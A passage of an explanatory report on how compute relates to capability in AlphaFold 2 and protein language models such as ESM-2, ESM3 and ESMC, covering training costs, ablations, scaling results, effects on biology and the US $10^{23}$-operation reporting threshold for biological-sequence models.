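Two features of the contest make the change look more sudden than it was. CASP takes place only every two years, so its results don't show the progress made in between. John Jumper, AlphaFold 2's lead author, recalls in the talk *Nobel Laureate John Jumper* that his team improved the system about one percent at a time, and that what mattered was passing the accuracy that experimental biologists needed. The proteins also differ from one contest to the next. *OpenProteinSet* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged only 74.6 on the 2022 set, so a gap of several points between two years' winners may come from differences in the proteins.

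Neither effect accounts for most of the rise. All the programs faced the same proteins in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, against 2.8 Å for the runner-up. This error is a distance rather than a count of residues within a cutoff, so the scoring did not create the gap as it did some of the jumps in language model performance.

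In 2016, a forecaster extending the existing trend would have put experimental accuracy decades away. After the 20-point rise of 2018, a forecaster who assumed another rise of the same size would have predicted a score of about 80 for 2020, which is low but close enough to have been useful. The field made neither forecast, and Hill and Stein describe conference attendees "in shock" at the result. Even with hindsight, experts disagreed about how far ahead DeepMind was. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University researcher who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that academic groups would have needed at least five or six more years. He had earlier said ten, while a friend of his said two.

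### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases of billions of protein sequences for relatives of the target protein, such as versions of it in other species. It lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, where each row is a sequence and each column is a position in the chain. The table contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so their columns tend to vary together over evolution. When two columns far apart in the chain vary together, the residues are probably close together in the folded protein. The program can also look up solved structures of similar proteins, called templates, but it does nearly as well without them.

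The alignment goes into a neural network with about 93 million parameters, roughly 1/2,000 as many as GPT-3. The first and larger part, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 blocks that work on two tables. One is the alignment, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues, which comes to represent their relative position. Within the alignment, attention moves information between positions and between sequences. Each block then combines columns $i$ and $j$ of the alignment, sums the result over all the sequences, and uses it to update the entry for the pair $(i, j)$. This step lets the network use correlated mutations as evidence that two residues are close. The pair table in turn influences which positions in the alignment attend to each other.

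The pair table must describe something that can exist in three dimensions. Distances obey the triangle inequality,

$$d_{ik} \le d_{ij} + d_{jk}$$

so if residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C are at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 does not impose this as a rule. Instead, each pair's entry receives information from the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to, which makes it easy for the network to learn consistency. AlQuraishi regards this as a general lesson in design: DeepMind put its knowledge of geometry into the paths along which information travels, where other groups, including his own, had tried to enforce the geometry mathematically.

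A second part, the structure module, produces the coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid object with a position and an orientation. All the residues start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place over eight rounds. During these rounds it ignores the bonds that hold the chain together, so it can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. The module uses invariant point attention, a form of attention whose results do not depend on which way the whole protein is facing. Small additional networks place the side chains and estimate how accurate the prediction is at each residue.

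The program then feeds its output back in and repeats the whole computation, by default three more times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each of the 48 blocks in each of the four passes. For one bacterial protein, the correct fold appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the structure many times and needed nearly its full depth.

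DeepMind trained the network on experimentally solved structures and then expanded the training data through self-distillation. The team had a trained network predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and one-quarter from experimentally solved structures.

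### How much compute it took

A training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning. Jumper and colleagues give no total in FLOP, but one can work out a ceiling from the hardware. A TPU v3 core performs at most about $6 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, and eleven days is $9.5 \times 10^5$ seconds:

$$128 \times (6 \times 10^{13}) \times (9.5 \times 10^{5}) \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

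Real training runs reach only part of the peak rate. At 40 percent, a reasonable assumption, the total is about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

GPT-3, from the same year, took $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 100 times as much. AlphaFold 2 used about one-eighth as much compute as the smaller GPT-3 model at which three-digit addition emerged. DeepMind trained five models for the final system, and an earlier one to make the self-distillation data. Even six full runs would come to only about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 6 percent of GPT-3's total. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes a later US executive order that set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained on biological sequences. One AlphaFold 2 run used about one-thirtieth of that amount.

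These totals leave out the compute used for research experiments. Jumper warns in his talk against looking only at the final model, because most of the compute goes to ideas that do not work. He gives no figure, but if the failed experiments used 100 times as much compute as the final run, the whole project would have needed about as much as GPT-3's training.

Predicting one protein's structure takes little compute, but predicting structures for all proteins takes a lot. A single model takes about one minute on one GPU to predict a chain of 384 residues, and about two hours for a chain of 2,500. At a minute each, the 200 million structures that DeepMind later published would take about 380 GPU-years. Jumper equates a TPU core roughly with a GPU, which would make this about 100 times the compute of the final training run. Using more compute per protein improved accuracy very little. For the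 contest, the team had averaged over several versions of each alignment, which made the network eight times slower, and they later found that accuracy was about the same without the averaging.

### What happens without each ingredient

A small training run suggests that a lack of compute had not held the field back, but does not prove it. Experiments that remove or reduce one ingredient at a time are better evidence.

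Jumper and colleagues retrained the network without various parts of its design and found that many of them contributed. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), Jumper answers the question of which parts mattered with "All of it". AlphaFold 2 was about 30 GDT points better than its predecessor. By Jumper's account, invariant point attention, which other researchers had credited with the improvement, explains only two or three of those points. Replacing the older type of network with a Transformer gained almost nothing.

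Removing one part at a time can also understate how much the parts contribute together. AlQuraishi points out that AlphaFold 2 does almost as well without invariant point attention as long as recycling remains, but considerably worse without both, presumably because each can partly substitute for the other. Similarly, removing one large sequence database lowered the score by 0.4 GDT points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1.

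The most informative experiments come from outside DeepMind, which had published the trained model without the code to train it. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in *OpenFold*, a project led by AlQuraishi's group, and matched its accuracy. They then trained their version again on much smaller sets of structures. The scores below, taken from early in training, measure how well a prediction reproduces distances between nearby residues on a scale from 0 to 1. Helices and sheets are the two most common local patterns in proteins.

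| Structures used for training | Number of chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| One-tenth of the known fold types | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| One-twentieth of the known fold types | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Proteins made mainly of helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Proteins made mainly of sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

When trained on 1,000 structures, the new design did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which had trained on more than 100,000 and had a median score of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. Jumper concludes that his team's research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. The comparison is rough because the two programs were tested on different proteins, but a gap this large is unlikely to disappear on a common test. The table also shows that variety matters more than quantity, since 10,000 random chains were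 more useful than 21,100 chains of one kind.

Ahdritz and colleagues also found that their model reached 90 percent of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours of a training run that took about 50,000. On a cluster of 44 GPUs, the size that the OpenFold team used, 1,500 GPU-hours is about a day and a half. The same share of AlphaFold 2's training compute, 3 percent, would be about $10^{20}$ FLOP. However, the remaining tenth of the accuracy matters more to a biologist than its size suggests. The fully trained model scored 0.90, so 90 percent of its accuracy is about 0.81, which is far better than the first AlphaFold but short of what an experimenter would accept in place of a measurement. Briefly trained models also miss the rarer local patterns. Most of the compute therefore went into the final gain in accuracy that made the model useful.

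The same project found a false threshold. Most training runs improved within a few thousand steps, but some stayed at a score of 0.30 to 0.35 for more than 10,000 steps and then suddenly passed 0.8. The delay resembles the randomly timed jumps in small language models, but here the researchers found a way to remove it. The original procedure capped the size of the main error for every protein in nine batches out of ten, which left the model with little to learn from at the start, when errors are huge. When Ahdritz and colleagues instead capped the error for nine-tenths of the proteins within each batch, all 15 of their test runs learned quickly. Anyone who had seen only a slow run would have overestimated the required compute several times over.

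None of these experiments took away the alignments, and AlphaFold 2 depends on them heavily. Its accuracy falls substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 or so adds little. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that alignments already contain a good deal of structural information, so training on 1,000 structures really means training on 1,000 structures and the evolutionary record of billions of sequences. For molecules without such a record, their result may not hold. (Later programs replace the alignment with a language model trained on protein sequences, which is the subject of the next section.)

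The solved structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1972. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish in journals. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses how much AlphaFold owes to those decades of experiments. At $100,000 each, the 132,000 structures in the table would have cost about $13 billion. The final training run took about 34,000 core-hours. Even at a generous $10 per core-hour, it would have cost about $340,000, as much as three or four structures.

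Every competitor had access to the same archive, so it cannot explain why DeepMind won. Compute is a weak explanation too, since Jumper describes the final run as within reach of academic resources. The OpenFold team, however, called the cost of training everything from scratch prohibitive and used AlphaFold 2's own predictions for the self-distillation step. Their full replication therefore relied on those predictions, but their runs on reduced data did not, because they skipped self-distillation.

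On this evidence, AlphaFold 2 could not have worked without the sequence databases, and on most proteins it could not have reached experimental accuracy without the new design. With a tenth of the archive it would probably have come close. Ample compute mattered most during the search for the design, when it let the team keep trying ideas after some failed. Around October 2018, according to the lecture slides, a first version that predicted coordinates directly scored about two GDT points below the existing AlphaFold. A group with enough compute for only one large run would have had good reason to stop there. An estimate of $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP is thus a threshold for someone who already knows how to build AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind must have used more compute to find the design.

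### What changed in biology

DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, covering almost all human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiments had until then covered only 17 percent of the residues in human proteins. A year after the release, the AlphaFold database held more than 200 million structures. Because the predictions arrived so suddenly, Hill and Stein could compare research before and after they appeared.

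Laboratories kept depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank at the same rate or slightly faster through early 2024, which suggests that predictions were not replacing experiments. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. They also did not shift much towards proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts poorly.

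Hill and Stein consider whether structural biologists simply keep doing what they are good at. But a prediction is also an imperfect substitute for a measurement. In one comparison they cite, about a tenth of the residues that AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. The program also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a biologist may want its shape when a drug is attached. Some proteins switch between quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports on a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without the alternative shapes. It predicted 57 percent of those shapes correctly but systematically failed on fold-switching proteins. A GDT score of 90 is a threshold for predicting one static structure, and the threshold differs for other questions.

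Experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for measuring structures. The most common way to measure a protein's structure is to fire X-rays at a crystal of it and work out the structure from the pattern the X-rays make. This is much easier when researchers can start from a similar structure, and doing so is called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold 2, researchers used molecular replacement 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no similar solved structure than for proteins that had one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. For proteins with no similar solved structure, more than half of the structures solved by molecular replacement with a reported starting model began from an AlphaFold prediction.

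To measure the effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein divided about 547,000 well-studied proteins into those with an experimental structure before July 2021 and those without. The predictions gave researchers a great deal of new information about the second group but little about the first. Hill and Stein then compared growth in the number of papers on each group, leaving out papers that report structures. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, but afterwards research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent in 2024 alone. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that some other event in 2021 caused the shift.

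This is good evidence that the predictions changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that biology as a whole sped up. If a laboratory switches from a familiar protein to an unfamiliar one, the relative measure rises even though the total number of papers stays the same. The estimate also depends on which proteins count as solved. When Hill and Stein also counted every protein with a moderately similar solved relative as solved, the effect fell to between 7 and 17 percent.

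Early drug research showed no comparable change. One of the first steps towards a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a target protein. In the three years after the release, published tests of this kind did not increase for the newly predicted proteins relative to the others. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies often keep such tests private, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

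### The bottleneck argument

Why might a tool transform one step of research and leave the end result almost unchanged? Suppose the step takes up a fraction $f$ of a project's time and a tool makes it $k$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

Hill and Stein give 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug. If finding the structure takes one year out of twelve, a tool that finds it instantly speeds up the project by only 9 percent, because animal studies and clinical trials take as long as before. The proportion of money saved is even smaller. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Jumper put the cost of a structure at about $100,000 and that of a drug at about $1 billion, a ratio of one to ten thousand.

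But the formula assumes that researchers continue the same projects, and a new tool can make other projects possible. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but did not understand how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold revealed the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, which they then tested experimentally. The lack of a structure had been holding the work back, and obtaining one led to a discovery. Such cases may explain why basic research responded to AlphaFold 2 sooner than drug development did.

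Hill and Stein think the lack of new drug research probably stems from companies needing to know what a protein does, and whether it contributes to a disease, before they pay for binding tests. A predicted structure does not show this, so someone still has to disable the gene in cells or animals and see what happens. Hill and Stein reject another explanation, that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15 percent.

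More predictions can even lengthen the queue for experiments. If a laboratory comes up with 12 hypotheses a year and can test 10, its backlog grows by 2 a year. If an AI tool then doubles the number of hypotheses without increasing testing capacity, the backlog grows by 14 a year. In Google's 2026 "AI in Science" survey, nearly half of researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This fits the argument, although a survey cannot measure how many of those hypotheses deserve a test.

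Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to diseases began to increase around 2023. If Hill and Stein are right that companies' lack of such knowledge explains the drug results, published binding tests on the same proteins should increase some years later. If the tests do not increase, the delay has some other cause, and better structure predictions would do little to shorten it.

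## Protein language models and the limits of scale

AlphaFold 2 gets its evolutionary evidence from an alignment assembled for each new protein. A protein language model learns much of the same evidence in advance, by training on millions of sequences to predict amino acids from the ones around them. Developers train these models in series that share a design and dataset and differ mainly in size. Such a series is a cleaner test of the idea of a compute threshold than AlphaFold was, because DeepMind changed nearly everything between its two CASP entries. A language model can also attempt many biological tasks, and the effect of scale depends heavily on the task.

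### How filling in gaps reveals structure

In 2023, Lin, Akin and colleagues, in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, presented ESM-2, a series of Transformers that Meta had trained on protein sequences alone. The training procedure hides 15 percent of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model assigns probabilities to the hidden ones. The loss is

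$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible rest of the sequence.

The formula contains nothing about shape, but residues that touch tend to vary together, as they do in AlphaFold 2's alignments. Suppose positions 10 and 80 touch in the folded protein. Across the protein's relatives, each position has a positive charge half the time and a negative charge the other half, and in nine relatives out of ten the two charges are opposite. A model that ignores position 80 can only give each charge at position 10 a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, but using position 80 can reduce the average loss to 0.33. To get this improvement, the model has to learn which of the many other positions helps predict position 10, and that is the position touching it.

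In a Transformer, this link appears in the attention patterns. Lin and colleagues used a simple linear formula to turn ESM-2's attention into a map of contacts, meaning pairs of residues within 8 Å of each other. For a protein of $L$ residues, they took the $L$ most likely long-range contacts on the map and counted how many were real.

A model can learn all this without learning any physics. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) started from a consistent error in predictions for isoforms, which are alternative versions of a protein that often lack part of the chain. The models predicted structured fragments. We would expect this error from a model that has stored which stretches of sequence go together, because it cannot work out that a fold with a piece missing may fall apart.

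### Smooth averages, sudden proteins

ESM-2 comes in six sizes, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues compared them after the same 270,000 training steps on the same database, so training compute rises roughly in proportion to size. At six FLOP per parameter per token, and assuming batches of 2 to 3 million tokens, training took about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for the smallest model and $5 \times 10^{22}$ to $7 \times 10^{22}$ for the largest.

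Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per amino acid, measures how well each model predicts sequences. It is roughly the number of amino acids the model has narrowed each position down to, so random guessing gives 20 and perfect prediction gives 1. On proteins held out of training, perplexity fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest.

The team trained a small network to convert each model's internal representations into atomic coordinates. They scored the resulting structures by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for a correct overall fold. The largest model averaged 0.72 on 194 recently solved proteins from CAMEO, a continuous assessment of structure prediction, and 0.55 on 51 harder proteins from the 2020 CASP contest. These scores were 14 and 17 percent higher than those of the model with 150 million parameters, which implies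 that the smaller model scored about 0.63 and 0.47. A hundredfold increase in size thus raised the average on the harder set from just below the threshold to just above it.

Average accuracy followed perplexity almost exactly across the models, with correlations of −0.99 on the CASP proteins and −1.00 on CAMEO. A high correlation is easy to get with so few models, all improving together, but the average shows no sign of a jump. At each increase in model size, however, predictions for a few proteins improved sharply while the rest changed little. Lin and colleagues give the full record for two proteins, 7QQA from CAMEO and T1056 from CASP, measuring error as the root mean square distance between predicted and true positions.

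| Parameters | 7QQA: error (Å) | 7QQA: perplexity | T1056: error (Å) | T1056: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 7.7 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 35 million | 7.0 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 150 million | 3.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 650 million | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 15 billion | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

The loss jumped too, so the scoring did not create these jumps. Between 35 and 150 million parameters, the loss on 7QQA fell by 0.51 per amino acid, slightly more than the average loss fell over the whole series. Between 3 and 15 billion parameters, the loss on T1056 fell by 1.16, more than twice as much. This resembles the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a smooth curve is the sum of many abrupt gains, with protein families in place of skills. However, Lin and colleagues chose the two proteins as striking examples, and a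 training run with a different random seed might have moved either jump to another model size.

The structural error on T1056 fluctuated around 4 Å while the model grew 375-fold, so a forecaster who followed only that measure would have had no warning of the improvement that followed. Perplexity fell steadily over the same range, but its trend gave no sign of its later sharp drop from 6.7 to 2.1.

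The model size at which structure prediction improves for a protein depends partly on how many of its relatives are in the training data. Accuracy on proteins with many relatives rose steeply and levelled off in the smaller models, while accuracy on proteins with few relatives was still rising at 15 billion parameters. The threshold for predicting protein structure therefore varies across the whole range of model sizes, and well-studied families reach it first.

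### Doing without the alignment

For practical use, Lin and colleagues built ESMFold, which joins the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 to a folding network similar to AlphaFold 2's but without the parts that process alignments. ESMFold averaged 0.83 on the CAMEO proteins and 0.68 on the CASP proteins, compared with 0.88 and 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 did far worse than ESMFold when the team gave it a single sequence without an alignment, although DeepMind had not trained it to work that way.

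ESM-2's perplexity accounts for much of the accuracy gap between ESMFold and AlphaFold 2. ESMFold matched AlphaFold 2 on the 18 CASP proteins for which ESM-2's perplexity was below 7. On one protein with a perplexity of 16.6, ESMFold scored 0.64 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.93. Looking up a protein's relatives still helps when the language model has not learned its family. This remains true of ESMFold2, the 2026 successor, which accepts an alignment of related sequences as an optional input to improve accuracy on difficult targets, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*.

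The folding network contributed more than scale did. ESMFold's scores are 0.11 and 0.13 higher than those of the 15-billion-parameter model with the simple converter, even though its language model is five times smaller. Making the language model a hundred times larger had added only about 0.09 and 0.08. ESMFold was also trained on about 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, although leaving these out reduced accuracy only slightly.

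ESMFold's main advantage is speed. It predicts the structure of a 384-residue protein in 14 seconds on one GPU, six times faster than a single AlphaFold 2 model, and it skips a search for related sequences that can take more than ten minutes. Meta used about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, or about 77 GPU-years, to predict 617 million structures, mostly from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. That is about four GPU-seconds per protein, though only 36 percent of the predictions had high confidence. Training in effect replaces the evolutionary search, so the developer does that computation once instead of repeating it for each protein.

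### ESM3 and ESMC

Members of the Meta team later founded the company EvolutionaryScale, where they trained a much larger model, ESM3. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) puts ESM3's training compute at $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about 350 times that of AlphaFold 2's final training run. The model has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens from 2.78 billion proteins. By the six-FLOP rule, this compute would cover about 1.8 trillion tokens, so training must have gone through the data more than twice.

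ESM3 represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as tokens, and it is trained to predict the hidden ones when some of each are masked, so a user can specify part of a protein and let the model fill in the rest. In one set of tests, the prompt fixes the positions of a few amino acids that are far apart in the chain but close together in space, and the model has to design a protein around them. In *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale describes success on such tasks as emerging with scale. The difference between model sizes became clearer after finetuning that rewarded good solutions, so a test of the untuned models would have understated what the largest could do. Snell and colleagues found a similar effect of finetuning in language models.

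ESM3 also designed a new green fluorescent protein, a type of molecule that biologists use to make parts of cells visible. In a first round of 96 designs, one protein glowed despite being unlike any in nature, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that protein, the model produced 96 more designs. The best was about as bright as natural proteins and differed from the nearest of them at 96 of its 229 positions. Because researchers used laboratory results to choose the starting point for the second round, this success doesn't establish a compute threshold for the model alone.

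The latest series, ESMC, returns to sequences only. Biohub's *ESMC*, from the research organisation that now runs the ESM project, lists three sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC 300M | 300 million | $1.26 \times 10^{22}$ |
| ESMC 600M | 600 million | $2.17 \times 10^{22}$ |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | $2.37 \times 10^{23}$ |

Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that contact map accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Biohub fitted this line to smaller experiments, and the accuracy of the three finished models was close to what the line predicted. This is the closest result in this section to a successful forecast, but Biohub published the prediction together with the outcome, and the prediction is for an average over many proteins.

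Biohub also reports that the 600-million-parameter model approaches the accuracy of the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. The smaller model has 25 times fewer parameters but trained for far longer, so by the estimate above it still needed a third to a half as much training compute. ESMC also had much more varied data. Its training set contains about 2.5 billion clusters of similar sequences, against 43 million for ESM-2. These counts are only roughly comparable because the two projects defined clusters differently, but a shortage of data may well explain some of the weak returns to size in the older series.

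How a model represents proteins also matters. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues, 2026) replaced the 20 amino acids with an alphabet of 4,096 symbols that also carry information about an amino acid's surroundings. In the paper's fits of loss against compute, the exponent rose from 0.020 to 0.038. If loss follows a pure power law, reducing it by 10 percent takes about 190 times as much compute with the first exponent and 16 times as much with the second. This comparison somewhat overstates the new alphabet's advantage, because the information in the alphabet came from a trained ESM-2 model and the two losses measure different things.

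### Where more scale stops helping

Structure prediction scales best, but many biologists care more about what a given mutation does to a protein, such as whether it disables an enzyme. ProteinGym, the standard benchmark for this, collects experiments in which laboratories made many mutants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. A language model can rank the mutants by the probability it gives to each sequence, without training on any such measurements. The benchmark scores this ranking by its Spearman correlation with the ranking from the laboratory measurements, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

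ESM-2's average score on ProteinGym rises with model size up to 650 million parameters, then falls slightly at 3 billion and again at 15 billion. Researchers call such a decline inverse scaling. Pourmirzaei and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which ESM-2 models larger than 150 million parameters brought only marginal gains relative to the compute needed to run them, so they built their own system on the 150-million-parameter model.

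One possible explanation is the training loss. Suppose a large model gives the natural amino acid at some position a probability of 0.99. The other 19 share the remaining 0.01, and ProteinGym tests how well the model ranks them. Reordering them would not change the loss on that protein, so training on it does not improve the ranking. A smaller model that had learned only general rules about which amino acids resemble each other might rank them better.

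More data does not reliably help either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested 14 AMPLIFY models on 213 ProteinGym datasets. The models share a design and training scheme, but each was trained on a different yearly snapshot, from 2011 to 2024, of UniRef100, a public database of protein sequences. The average correlation rose and fell from year to year and never exceeded 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021, while the database gained a billion sequences.

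Laboratory measurements helped much more. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the models' representations using 10 percent of the measured mutants in a dataset, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 percent it reached about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a random split can put mutations at the same position in both the training and test sets. In stricter tests that kept all mutations at a position in the same set, more measurements still improved the predictions, but the age of the sequence database made no consistent difference.

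Results were more encouraging for beta-lactamase, a well-studied protein that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin. The correlation rose from about 0.25 for the earliest models to more than 0.6 for later ones. But a regression trained on a single laboratory dataset reached about 0.6 with any of the models, including the one from 2011, so one experiment raised the correlation about as much as a decade of growth in the sequence database.

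Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached data saturation, since their performance still depends on which sequences they are trained on. But the scores fluctuate without a trend, which would also happen if extra sequences had stopped helping and the differences came from chance. The inference is weak because the study has only one training run per snapshot and cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its data also show that the newer sequences are increasingly similar to those already in the database, so a billion more of them may add little information.

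The same is true of ordinary language models. Spinner and colleagues cite an analysis by Lourie and colleagues (2025), which found that performance improved predictably with scale on only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent). On the others, performance rose and fell, got worse with scale or showed no trend. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that any particular ability will improve.

### A loss threshold for generating proteins

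*AMix-1* (2025) tries to find the loss at which a protein model becomes able to generate sequences with a chosen structure. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 1.7 billion parameters on about 41.5 million sequences. Each model learned to recover a protein from a version blurred by random noise. They first fitted scaling laws for the loss at several noise levels, then looked for the loss at which the generated proteins improved.

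For the second step, the models regenerated 20 CAMEO proteins from blurred versions. The researchers measured the share of amino acids recovered, then used ESMFold to predict the structures of the original and new sequences and compared them. At medium noise, the structural scores stayed almost flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. Models of every size followed the same pattern, as language models do when researchers plot their abilities against loss. At very high and very low noise, the structural scores never rose sharply, and the loss stopped improving with model size.

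In principle, the two steps together give a forecast, because the scaling law converts compute into loss and the second curve converts loss into ability. But loss falls very slowly as models grow. The fitted constants for one medium noise level imply that, with a trillion training tokens, growing the model from 8 million to 1.7 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 6 percent. The fit's average error on later training data was 1.66 percent, more than a quarter of that reduction. A small error in estimating the critical loss would therefore change the required model size by a large factor.

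Twenty proteins are also a small sample, and ESMFold is an imperfect measure because it relies on a language model with its own weaknesses. The researchers did not need the largest model to succeed in the laboratory. They used the 650-million-parameter version to design 40 variants of AmeR, a protein that switches genes off, and the best was up to 50 times as active as the natural one.

### Why one run has many thresholds

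A training run has a single loss, but different tasks depend on different parts of what the model learns while reducing it. Contacts between residues help to predict hidden amino acids in almost every protein, so learning more about structure keeps lowering the loss. But natural sequences are only indirect evidence of how a mutant would perform in a particular laboratory test, because they show which proteins survived evolution.

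The probability of a sequence also reflects evolutionary history, such as which lineages happened to survive and which organisms biologists have sequenced most. Suppose that a model's score for a mutant is the sum of two independent parts, one that tracks how well the protein works, with variance $F$, and one that tracks history, with variance $H$. The correlation between the score and the protein's performance is then

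$$r = \sqrt{\frac{F}{F + H}}$$

If performance and history contribute equal variance, the correlation is 0.71. If a larger model captures the same variance from performance but three times as much from history, the correlation falls to 0.5. The larger model then predicts natural sequences better but the effects of mutations worse. The size of this drop is only illustrative, but the same mechanism could cause the slight decline in the ESM-2 series.

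For structure prediction, a developer can reach the threshold by using more compute for the same kind of training. For some mutation tasks, there may be no compute threshold, because the sequences don't contain the necessary information. Laboratory measurements supply it directly, which would explain why a few of them improved Spinner and colleagues' predictions more than years of new sequences did.

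### The $10^{23}$ line in American law

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. Companies with models above the threshold had to disclose their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better criteria.

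The order did not explain why the threshold was set at $10^{23}$. One of its concerns was AI that could make biological weapons easier to design, and a specialised model can become powerful in biology with far less compute than a general one. AlphaFold 2 is an example, but its final training run used far less compute than even this threshold, which shows how hard it is to choose one.

At least one model had already passed the threshold when the order appeared. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese model from July 2023 with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, which comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. ESM3 exceeded the threshold tenfold in 2024. However, it was trained on structures and functions as well as sequences, and the order did not define "primarily", so it was unclear whether the threshold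 applied. ESMC 6B exceeded the threshold by a factor of 2.4. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, also exceeded it in February 2025, with about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

The evidence from the ESM series gives no reason to set the threshold at $10^{23}$ operations in particular. Every ESM-2 model falls below it, including the one that made the late jump on T1056, and so does the ESMC model that nearly matches the largest ESM-2 model. Training compute is a fair guide to how much a model has learned about protein structure when the data and design stay the same, but it predicts other abilities poorly. The harmful abilities that worried the government may depend more on laboratory data than on scale.

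President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and set no new compute threshold. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, but the draft kept only the general threshold of $10^{26}$, and the department had not completed the rule before the revocation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also uses $10^{26}$ and applies to general-purpose models. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ also applies to general-purpose models, and ESM3 used about a ninth of that amount.

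Biohub instead based its decision to release ESMC 6B's parameters to the public in 2026 on an assessment by its safety team, which tested how much the model helped with specific tasks relevant to misuse.

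## Weather forecasting and particle physics

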